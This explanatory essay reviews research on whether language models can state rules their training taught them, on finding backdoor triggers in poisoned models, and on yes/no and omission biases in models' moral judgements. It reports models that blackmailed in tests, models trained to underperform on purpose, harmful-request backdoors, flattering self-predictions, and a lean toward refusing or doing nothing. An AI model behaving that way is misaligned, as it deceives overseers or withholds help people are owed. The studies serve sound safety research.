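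The commenter called such knowledge "denormalized", a term from database design. If four family members use the same website, its database can store their address once and link all four accounts to it, so one correction updates everyone. It can also store a copy of the address in each account, which makes lookup faster, but then any correction has to be made four times. If a model's values are like the copied addresses, teaching it not to deceive people in conversation might not make it honest when it writes a report on its own.

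Some of Kutasov and colleagues' observations fit this idea. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Better training conversations didn't close this gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

But different behaviour in two contexts doesn't prove that a model has two copies of a value. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. If so, it may have one idea of good conduct and treat the AI in the scenario as a character who doesn't share it. A model can also fail to notice that one of its values applies, or give more weight to a goal in its instructions.

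The advice training results are also evidence against completely separate copies. If a model's standards for advising people were unconnected to the standards for its own actions, teaching it to give better advice wouldn't have stopped it from blackmailing anyone. A more direct test would be to change a value in one context and check in which other contexts it also changes, as Xu and colleagues did with facts and their reversals.

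The commenter expected future models to have more unified knowledge, and so was sceptical of alignment methods that rely on fragmented knowledge. The gap in Opus 4.5 and Lindsey's assessment suggest that some fragmentation remains, whatever its cause. But separate copies of a norm for different contexts would explain only a failure of breadth, where the norm doesn't carry over from one context to another. A failure of order would require separate copies for two wordings of the same norm, as many models seem to have for a fact and its reverse.

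### A moral norm trained in one order

None of these studies trains a model on a moral norm in one order and tests it in the other. There doesn't seem to be such a study elsewhere either, though a small or recent one could easily have been missed. The work on question-and-answer instructions comes closest, but those instructions have no moral content.

Familiar norms would be hard to use in this experiment because models have probably already learned them in both orders. Researchers could instead adapt the test about auditors and logs to an invented norm, such as "Don't name the donor when a gift is for a school." If order matters, a model trained only on action-first wordings would name schools' donors more often than one trained only on condition-first wordings.

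An invented norm is still somewhat arbitrary, but the researchers could add a reason based on concepts the model has already learned, such as that teachers who know who gave the money could favour the donor's children. A model that has learned this reason might infer the norm from it when writing about a school, even if it never learned a link from schools to the rule. Comparing models trained on the norm with and without the reason would show whether learning the reason protects against the reversal curse. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with more ethical reasoning worked much better than examples of good conduct alone, which makes such protection plausible, but they didn't test it with a change of order.

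## Can a model state the rule that its training examples taught it?

The chatbot experiments trained a model on a description, such as that Pangolin answers in German, and tested whether the model would act on it. Researchers can also test the reverse by training a model on examples that all follow an unstated rule and then asking it what the rule is.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this with attitudes to risk. They collected 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% probability of winning $100. They kept words like "risk" and "chance" out of the questions. They fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to always choose the risky option, and others to choose the safe one.

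When the researchers asked the risk-trained GPT-4o to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The copy trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". Unmodified GPT-4o gave varied answers, most often "balanced". The Llama models showed the same pattern on a wider set of questions.

A model can also identify a goal that its training examples taught it. In a game called Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without using the word themselves. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations that never contained the word "bark", but in which the assistant steered towards it by bringing up things like hikes in the forest. When asked which of 100 words it had learned to make people say, the model picked "bark" more than 90% of the time.

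Models can report worse traits too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 in a way that made it broadly harmful, then reversed the change with further training. The harmful version rated itself as more harmful than the original and repaired versions rated themselves.

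### Naming the condition

Many rules apply only in certain circumstances, and here the models did much worse. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to steer towards "bark" if the user mentioned a made-up "SEP code" starting with 392, and towards "ring" if the code started with 718. Researchers call hidden conditional behaviour like this a backdoor, and the condition its trigger. How well the models described it depended on what the question supplied:

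| The question supplies | The model must give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | The behaviour | About as good as with an unconditional goal |
| Neither | Whether its behaviour depends on some feature of the message | 0.95 probability of "yes", against 0.75 for a control model |
| The behaviour and a list of conditions | The matching condition | Right more often than other options |
| The behaviour | The condition, in its own words | No success |

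The control model had trained on the same conversations, but with codes that didn't predict the word. The multiple-choice result comes from an updated version of the study, which also covers backdoors in investment choices and computer code. Betley, Bao and colleagues summarize the updated version in a post.

Betley and colleagues suspect that the reversal curse explains why the model failed the question "What is my SEP code if you want me to say 'bark'?" In training, the code came before the conversation about bark, but the question gives the word and asks for the code. Separately trained copies of GPT-4o failed a similar question about a character called Quanta-Lingua. When a prompt told one of these copies to simulate Quanta-Lingua, it played the game with a different word, and it could also state Quanta-Lingua's word. But it never produced the character's name unless the name was already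 in the prompt.

This explanation is consistent with success on the multiple-choice question, because a model given a list of conditions can work forward from each one, as with the invented celebrities.

To test their suspicion, Betley and colleagues added some reversed examples to the training data, and the models could then name their conditions in free text. This would be expected if direction was the problem. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as flipping each training conversation, so that the model is given the reply and has to produce the message that led to it. But if the flipped conversations include the hidden condition, they also teach the model the answer, because it is trained to give that condition after that behaviour. So the result shows that these models can learn the reverse link, much as reverse training taught models reversed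 facts, but not that they had the link before the reversed examples were added.

### Why a disposition is easier to describe

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of fine-tuning changes a model internally. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the risk questions by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on contributed almost the same vector to the model's hidden state whatever the text was about, even a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. For the model trained on safe choices, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a single fixed vector by hand, with no other change, also made the model describe itself correctly.

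If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for a prompt $x$, and $v$ is the vector for risk, training on risky choices has roughly this effect:

$$h(x)\;\rightarrow\;h(x)+v$$

The vector is present both when the model chooses between lotteries and when someone asks it to describe itself. It makes the model pick the gamble in the first case and say "bold" in the second, so the model needn't look up a rule or recall its past choices.

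In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that one vector was also enough for models trained to write insecure code or play Make Me Say. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them rarely produced a correct self-description. So these models don't seem to have a general ability to observe themselves that training switches on.

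Betley and colleagues observed that the risk-trained model also tended to describe "my friend Lucy" as risk-seeking, which fits this account well and doesn't show self-knowledge. But after the researchers added training questions about a few other people, answered in GPT-4o's usual way, the model described itself as risk-seeking and nearly everyone else as normal, including people it hadn't trained on. Models can also report more than a general leaning. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts, and the models could then state those weights accurately, which a single push towards "risk" wouldn't be enough to produce.

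A conditional rule needs something more. In the same simplified notation, its effect is

$$h(x)\;\rightarrow\;h(x)+g(x)\,v$$

where $g(x)$ is close to 1 if the prompt contains the condition and close to 0 otherwise. When someone asks the model about itself and doesn't mention the code, $g(x)$ is close to 0 and the model answers much as it did before training. This explains why such models often fail to report even the behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested seven fine-tuned models, most of which misbehaved only under some condition, and found that they mostly didn't report the behaviour without special help.

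When the question includes the code, $g(x)$ is close to 1 and the model can describe what it does. To name the code, the model would have to find an $x$ that makes $g(x)$ large, but training only taught it to compute $g(x)$ from $x$.

Wang and colleagues' result for conditional risk-taking suggests that a model may have even less to report than this. Their model learned the behaviour almost perfectly but did worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor. They could also produce the conditional behaviour by adding the same vector to every prompt. They tentatively suggest that the trigger's tokens already carried some association with risk, and that the added vector made the model attend to it. If so, the model has no separate record of the condition to report.

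### Other explanations

Another possible reason, besides the reversal curse, is that developers usually train a chat model to predict only its replies. The condition is in the user's message, so the model may never have practised producing it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this explanation for one of their results in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They applied it to nine models that would comply with harmful requests if the requests were in cipher. For seven of the nine, the reports revealed at least once that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they didn't mention the cipher.

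This explanation can't be complete, because the assistant never said "bark" in training either, yet it could still name the word. But "bark" sums up what the replies were about, whereas a code starting with 392 has no connection with trees. A model may therefore be able to report things it never said, as long as they shaped its replies.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* has stronger evidence against the lack-of-practice explanation. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model. Each copy brought up its own topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a particular three-digit code. The researchers then trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies to make them name their topics. On the remaining 100, one version scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model.

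They next trained an adapter to name the code instead. It was trained on thousands of examples of the right kind of answer, yet it got 0 out of 100 right. The result was the same for all five models they tried. Guessing would be right about one time in a thousand, so the adapter had apparently learned nothing it could use on a new model.

Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the condition that triggers a behaviour may be harder in principle than naming the behaviour. They compare it to a program that scrambles its input and answers "yes" if the result matches a stored string. Anyone reading the program can see its possible answers, but finding an input that produces "yes" may be practically impossible. They call this partly speculation, and the comparison seems too strong for a three-digit code. An outsider could try all 1,000 codes, although the model has to answer without trying any.

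This explanation is compatible with the reversal curse. Training leaves no link from the behaviour to the condition, and the model can't easily work out the condition from the link it has, which runs from the condition to the behaviour. For many ordinary facts, a model can get around the missing link by checking candidates. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by checking famous actors. It has no such shortlist for a hidden condition, which could be any phrase.

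### Training a model to find its own trigger

Fine-tuning a company's model on a poisoned dataset can leave it with a backdoor that ordinary testing misses. If the model could name the backdoor's trigger, the company could remove the backdoor or block messages that contain the trigger. Shen and colleagues tried to train two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to name their triggers.

They scored a guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

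$$\text{score}=\frac{|s'\cap s|}{|s'\cup s|}$$

Here $s$ is the set of words in the trigger and $s'$ is the set in the guess. A perfect guess scores 1, and a two-word guess for a one-word trigger scores 0.5 if one of the words is right. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. Adding reversed examples helped very little. Even counting only the best of 200 guesses, the scores were 0.02 and 0.042.

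Reversed examples had worked for Betley and colleagues' much larger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because small models reason too poorly and because their backdoors were more complicated. The test's unfamiliar form may also have kept the models from using what they had learned, as an unfamiliar form did in Jang and colleagues' work on capitals. The reversed examples showed a reply and asked what message had led to it, while the test showed a request, explained what a backdoor is and asked for the trigger alone.

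The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons in writing and then proposes a trigger. A program attaches the proposed trigger to ten test requests and checks how often the bad behaviour appears. The more often the behaviour appears, the higher the model's reward, with a bonus for short proposals. The company needs to know what kind of misconduct to look for, but it doesn't need to know the trigger.

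Across five kinds of backdoor, the average best-of-five score rose to between about 0.54 and 1. In the lowest-scoring case, the model had found a shortened version of the trigger that also worked. In four of the five cases, the model went from almost no reward to a high one within a short stretch of training. A filter built from the model's guesses distinguished messages with triggers from those without, with an average accuracy of 95.6%. Retraining a model to behave well when it saw the guessed triggers also weakened the backdoor, in one case reducing the rate of bad behaviour from 79% to 5%.

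What Shen and colleagues call "self-awareness" looks at least partly like a search, in which the model makes guesses and is rewarded for the ones that work. Blind search can't explain all of it. With 100 requests, ten passes and eight guesses at a time, the model had about 8,000 tries. One trigger was a sequence of four nonsense strings, and the model had been trained to ignore incomplete versions, so it was very unlikely to find the full sequence by luck. It must have had some trace of the sequence already. That trace could easily have come from the reversed examples, which every model had seen before this stage, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training leaves one.

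### Asking a model about its own rules

All these models had special training that pushed them hard in one direction. Ordinary models' self-descriptions are much less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how often models misbehaved, made mistakes or gave in to pressure in various situations with the models' own predictions of those rates. The study used nine sets of tests and models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

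Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When models saw the same questions but were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28, so they seemed to be drawing on a general idea of how AI systems behave. Asking about the model itself mostly made the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

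The reversal curse can't explain these failures, because the questions gave the situation and asked what the model would do, which is the same order in which it acts. Describing a situation to a model may not have the same effect on it as putting it in that situation.

Special training can produce better reports, but it also produces false ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method trains a separate adapter for each model, using the data from that model's fine-tuning. It got at least one correct report in five tries for 66% of their prompts, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. But 29% of its individual reports, and 59% of the other adapter's, described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. Even the correct reports may leave out the condition that triggers the behaviour. For a model that switched to French when it saw a hidden marker, a report counted as correct if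 it mentioned the switch to French.

Some reports include a condition, but it may be the wrong one. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. The adapter often reported that the model gave wrong answers unless the user supplied a password. The password came from the adapter's training examples and was unrelated to these models.

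A model's "yes" can be nearly as uninformative as its "no". Betley and colleagues found that models with a backdoor answered "yes" 95% of the time when asked whether their behaviour depends on some unusual feature of the message, but models without one also did so 75% of the time. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, a "yes" raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 1.3%.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on conversations in which it attaches the log whenever an auditor asks. The model might be able to state that it often attaches logs, but it probably couldn't state when. If the company asked whether it would attach the log for an auditor, the answer might only reflect a guess about what a typical AI system would do. The company would learn more by sending the model requests from auditors and from other people and checking which replies include the log. This test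 only covers conditions that somebody thinks to try, so a method that proposes candidate conditions, like Shen and colleagues', is useful even if the model has no real insight into itself.

The company could also train the model on written statements of the rule, in both orders, so that it can answer the question directly. The answer would then come from the statements and not from the conduct. Small models learned to recite what Pangolin does without doing it, so a model that states its rule correctly may still leave out the log.

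## Do moral judgements survive turning the question round?

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If you shouldn't leave the call to help, you should stay on it. But a chat model asked separately whether you should leave and whether you should stay may well answer "no" to both.

The example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, an article about a study of moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave realistic dilemmas to people and four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They didn't train the models on any new rule, and each prompt contained the whole dilemma.

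The first study compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample. In 13 of its 22 dilemmas, a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. Two later studies, with 474 and 491 people, also varied how the question was worded. The last study used everyday situations adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

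In those everyday situations, turning the question round changed people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average. According to 404 Media, it changed the four models' choices by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Most of the models leaned towards "no", regardless of which choice "no" stood for.

The models also had a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. People have this bias too, but in the moral dilemmas it was stronger in the models. It may explain some of their apparent generosity. In the dilemmas about the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

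To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the biases come from chatbot training and not from pretraining.

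Asking whether someone "should" or "should not" do something gives a similar result. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models opposite proposals, such as "The hospital should override the refusal" and "The hospital should not override the refusal". Four small open models agreed with the "should" proposals 24% of the time and the "should not" proposals 23% of the time, so they rejected both proposals in many pairs.

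Rejecting both sentences isn't always a contradiction. Someone who thinks the hospital may override the refusal but doesn't have to should reject both. But people who read 198 of the models' responses found only one that took this view, and 13% gave reasons that contradicted the model's own decision. Counting every "disagree" with a prohibition as support for the action overstated genuine support by 38%, so the raw figures exaggerate how much the models' views changed.

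### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". Asking a model whether to leave a call, and then whether to stay on it, can distinguish them. A model with omission bias would answer "no" and then "yes", because doing nothing means staying on the call. A model that just prefers the word "no" would give that answer both times.

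Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a much larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying injured. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you decide whether to stop them. Someone who answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

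Here are the results for six of the eight models, as the percentage of pairs:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely chose inaction twice, but often chose action twice, which is just as inconsistent.

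Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both versions as omission bias. But "no" means doing nothing in both, so a model biased towards the word "no" would get the same score. Also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two biases, because doing nothing would then mean answering "yes". The percentages are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, and these produced "no" to both versions about 30% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the scenarios they left out.

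Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to be more consistent. Reasoning step by step and stating a moral principle before applying it both helped. Asking a model to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed scenario before answering, made the bias worse. They suggest that a model may form an early preference for inaction and then use its reasoning to justify that preference, unless it has to settle on a principle first.

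### Separating the judgement from the bias

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured what makes the answers change. The study used 20 dilemmas, nearly all with the same text as in Cheung and colleagues' materials. It tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the models could reason before answering. There were 1.35 million trials, each in a separate conversation. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to discuss the other two. With so many trials, the figures are precise for these 18 dilemmas, but they may not hold for others.

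In each dilemma, one course of action does more good overall but harms someone or breaks a moral rule. Huang asked the models whether they approved of this course and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the course when support means saying "yes", and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when support means saying "no". Then

$$z=p_++p_--1\qquad\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

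Here $z$ is the model's stance, from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), and $b$ is its bias towards "yes", which is negative if the model is biased towards "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 30% of the time. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model slightly favours the course of action but has a strong bias towards answering "yes". A researcher who asked only the first question would report 90% support, and one who asked only the second, 30%.

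Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had an average bias of −0.91, the largest in the study, and answered "no" to nearly every question. In a separate check with question pairs in Cheung and colleagues' style, its two answers should have been opposite but were only about 6% of the time. The problem Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 therefore extends beyond the models they tested.

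### A word, a position or a verdict

A model that keeps answering "no" could be biased toward the word itself or toward disagreeing. If the prompt ends with "Answer only with yes or no", the model could instead be biased toward whichever option comes last.

Huang separated the first two by also asking for "no or yes". If $b_{\text{yes first}}$ and $b_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases under the two orders, then

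$$b_{\text{word}}=\tfrac12\,(b_{\text{yes first}}+b_{\text{no first}})\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\tfrac12\,(b_{\text{yes first}}-b_{\text{no first}})$$

For Sonnet 4.5, the pull towards the word "no" was −0.70 and the pull towards the last option was −0.21, which add up to a bias of −0.91 when "no" came last. When "no" came first, the two pulls partly cancelled out, leaving a bias of about −0.5.

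To separate the word "no" from the act of disagreeing, Huang had the models answer with letters, sometimes with A for yes and B for no and sometimes the other way round, and again varied the order. A model biased towards disagreeing should choose whichever letter means "no". Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for either verdict (+0.04), although it tended to choose the letter B. This figure covers only 11 of the dilemmas, because many of the model's replies weren't in the required format, but it suggests that the model had no general tendency to reject things and was reacting to the form of the answer.

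GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, its ordinary yes-no bias was only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed the usual test of asking the question both ways. When letters stood for the answers, however, it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Whichever letter stood for "yes", it tended to agree both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. Replacing the letters with numbers or plus and minus signs gave much the same result.

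Huang describes this as a bias that the usual test can't reveal. But an ordinary "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, so the usual score should include a pull towards either. If Luna always leaned towards agreeing, something else must have cancelled this out when it answered in words. Alternatively, the lean may appear only when the model has to translate its answer into a code.

The result also depends on how the researcher turns the question round. Huang's main test changed a single word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang used Cheung and colleagues' method of rewriting the whole question so that "yes" meant choosing the other course. Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict then shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be chance, and its ordinary bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. Luna therefore looks almost unbiased when one word is changed, but clearly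 biased towards "no" when the whole question is rewritten.

In the earlier paper *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that previous findings about language models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

Letting a model reason first often helped. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's ordinary bias hardly changed, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Some models that were allowed to reason briefly almost never did, so a "low" reasoning setting may mean no reasoning at all.

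### A steadier judgement underneath

An unreliable answer doesn't prove that the model has no settled view. To look for one, Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each course was, for example from 0 to 10. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the model's graded stance on a dilemma is

$$\theta=\bar a_{\text{course}}-\bar a_{\text{alternative}}$$

where each $\bar a$ is an average over several wordings and scales, some of them with the numbers reversed. The ratings held up fairly well when the wording changed. Across differently worded versions, $\theta$ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

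Finally, Huang removed the answer options. The models described in their own words what they would do, and a separate judge model recorded which course they had chosen. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite choices. About 97.5% of the answers contained a clear choice.

These free-text choices tracked the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations tested this way. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question, the correlation was 0.84. So its ratings and free-text choices reflected much the same moral views, even though its yes-or-no answers did not.

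The method can also detect real disagreement between models. In a dilemma called "Rwanda", Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the sacrificial option a score of +0.99, while other leading models averaged −0.67. This looks like a difference in judgement rather than an effect of the answer format, because Gemini rated the sacrifice acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable". Its explanations also supported the sacrifice, and it chose the same option in free text.

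The correlation shows only that a model ranks the dilemmas in a similar order both times. It would be just as high if the model's free-text answers were consistently more in favour of breaking a rule than its ratings. The dilemmas are also established ones that the models may have seen in training, and a model might judge those more consistently than new ones.

### Would an unlearned direction look like this?

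When a model judges an action differently after the question is turned round, the fault seems to lie in how it converts its judgement into an answer. This bias resembles the reversal curse, in which a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son. However, the reversal curse largely goes away when the fact is in the prompt, whereas this bias appears even though the dilemma and the question are both there.

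That argument isn't quite enough, because the model's values are in its weights, not in the prompt. A model could in principle have learned when to approve of something without learning when to oppose it, but that would produce a different pattern of answers.

Huang's model of the bias shows what to look for. It treats each answer as the graded stance plus or minus a fixed push:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

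Here $m$ is the strength of the push, and a small $s$ means that the answers follow the stance sharply. Take a model with $m$ and $s$ both equal to 0.2. Then compare it with an imaginary model that has no push and judges well when asked whether it approves, but answers at random when asked whether it opposes, so that its $p_-$ is always 0.5. These are the values of $b$ that each would produce:

| Stance on the dilemma ($\theta$) | Push towards "yes" | "Oppose" never learned |
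|---|---|---|
| Strongly for (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Undecided (0) | 0.46 | 0 |
| Strongly against (−0.8) | 0.04 | −0.48 |

In Huang's results, the two answers agreed on dilemmas where the model clearly favoured one side and differed in a consistent direction where it was almost evenly split. This fits a push, which always acts the same way and matters most when the model is evenly split. With an unlearned direction, the answers would differ most where the model strongly favoured one side, and the sign of the difference would depend on which side that was.

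But the formula is only a rough description. Huang used it to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The average pull towards "no" was close to the prediction (−0.49 against −0.44), but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20.

The two problems also seem to come from different stages of training. Berglund and colleagues found the celebrity-parent asymmetry in versions of Llama-1 that had only been pretrained, but the pretrained Llama 3.1 had no yes-no bias. An imbalance in chatbot training could still cause the bias. If "no" is the rewarded answer more often than "yes" in the example conversations, a model may learn to favour "no". But this would affect many questions at once, whereas the reversal curse leaves a separate gap for each fact that appeared in only one order.

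So the yes-no bias is probably not the reversal curse in another form. But none of these studies taught a model a norm in one order and tested it in the other, so they don't show that values are exempt from the curse.

### When the test question contains "must"

These biases would still distort such a test. If researchers test the invented norm against naming donors to schools by asking "May you name the donor of a gift to a school?", a model that says "no" to most questions will pass without having learned the norm. If they ask "Must you leave out the donor's name?", the same model will fail even if it has learned the norm. Researchers who used the first question for the trained order and the second for the reverse would seem to have found a reversal curse for norms.

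The word "must" can also distort a model's judgement. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that don't state duties and asked models whether each one expressed an obligation. GPT-4o labelled 2% of them as obligations, but 98% after the researchers added words like "must" or "ought to". Adding "must not" had the same effect.

Some of this is reasonable. "You must take an umbrella" does have the form of an obligation, and the main question was whether the sentence was "deontic", which a careful reader could take to be about its form. But adding words like "must" changed GPT-4o's ratings much more than people's. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear one), people's average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

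The model also missed actual duties when they were stated without "must" or similar words. For these sentences, people gave an average of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30. A model like this might not recognize "Donors to schools stay anonymous" as a rule, and might treat "You must try the soup" as one. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the model worked examples that explained why each sentence did or didn't state an obligation.

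A fair test of the donor norm would therefore ask each question both with and without "must". It would also have the model write the thank-you letter, which doesn't call for a "yes" or "no". But a model with an omission bias might leave out the name without having learned the norm, so half of the invented norms should require the model to add something, such as the date of the gift.
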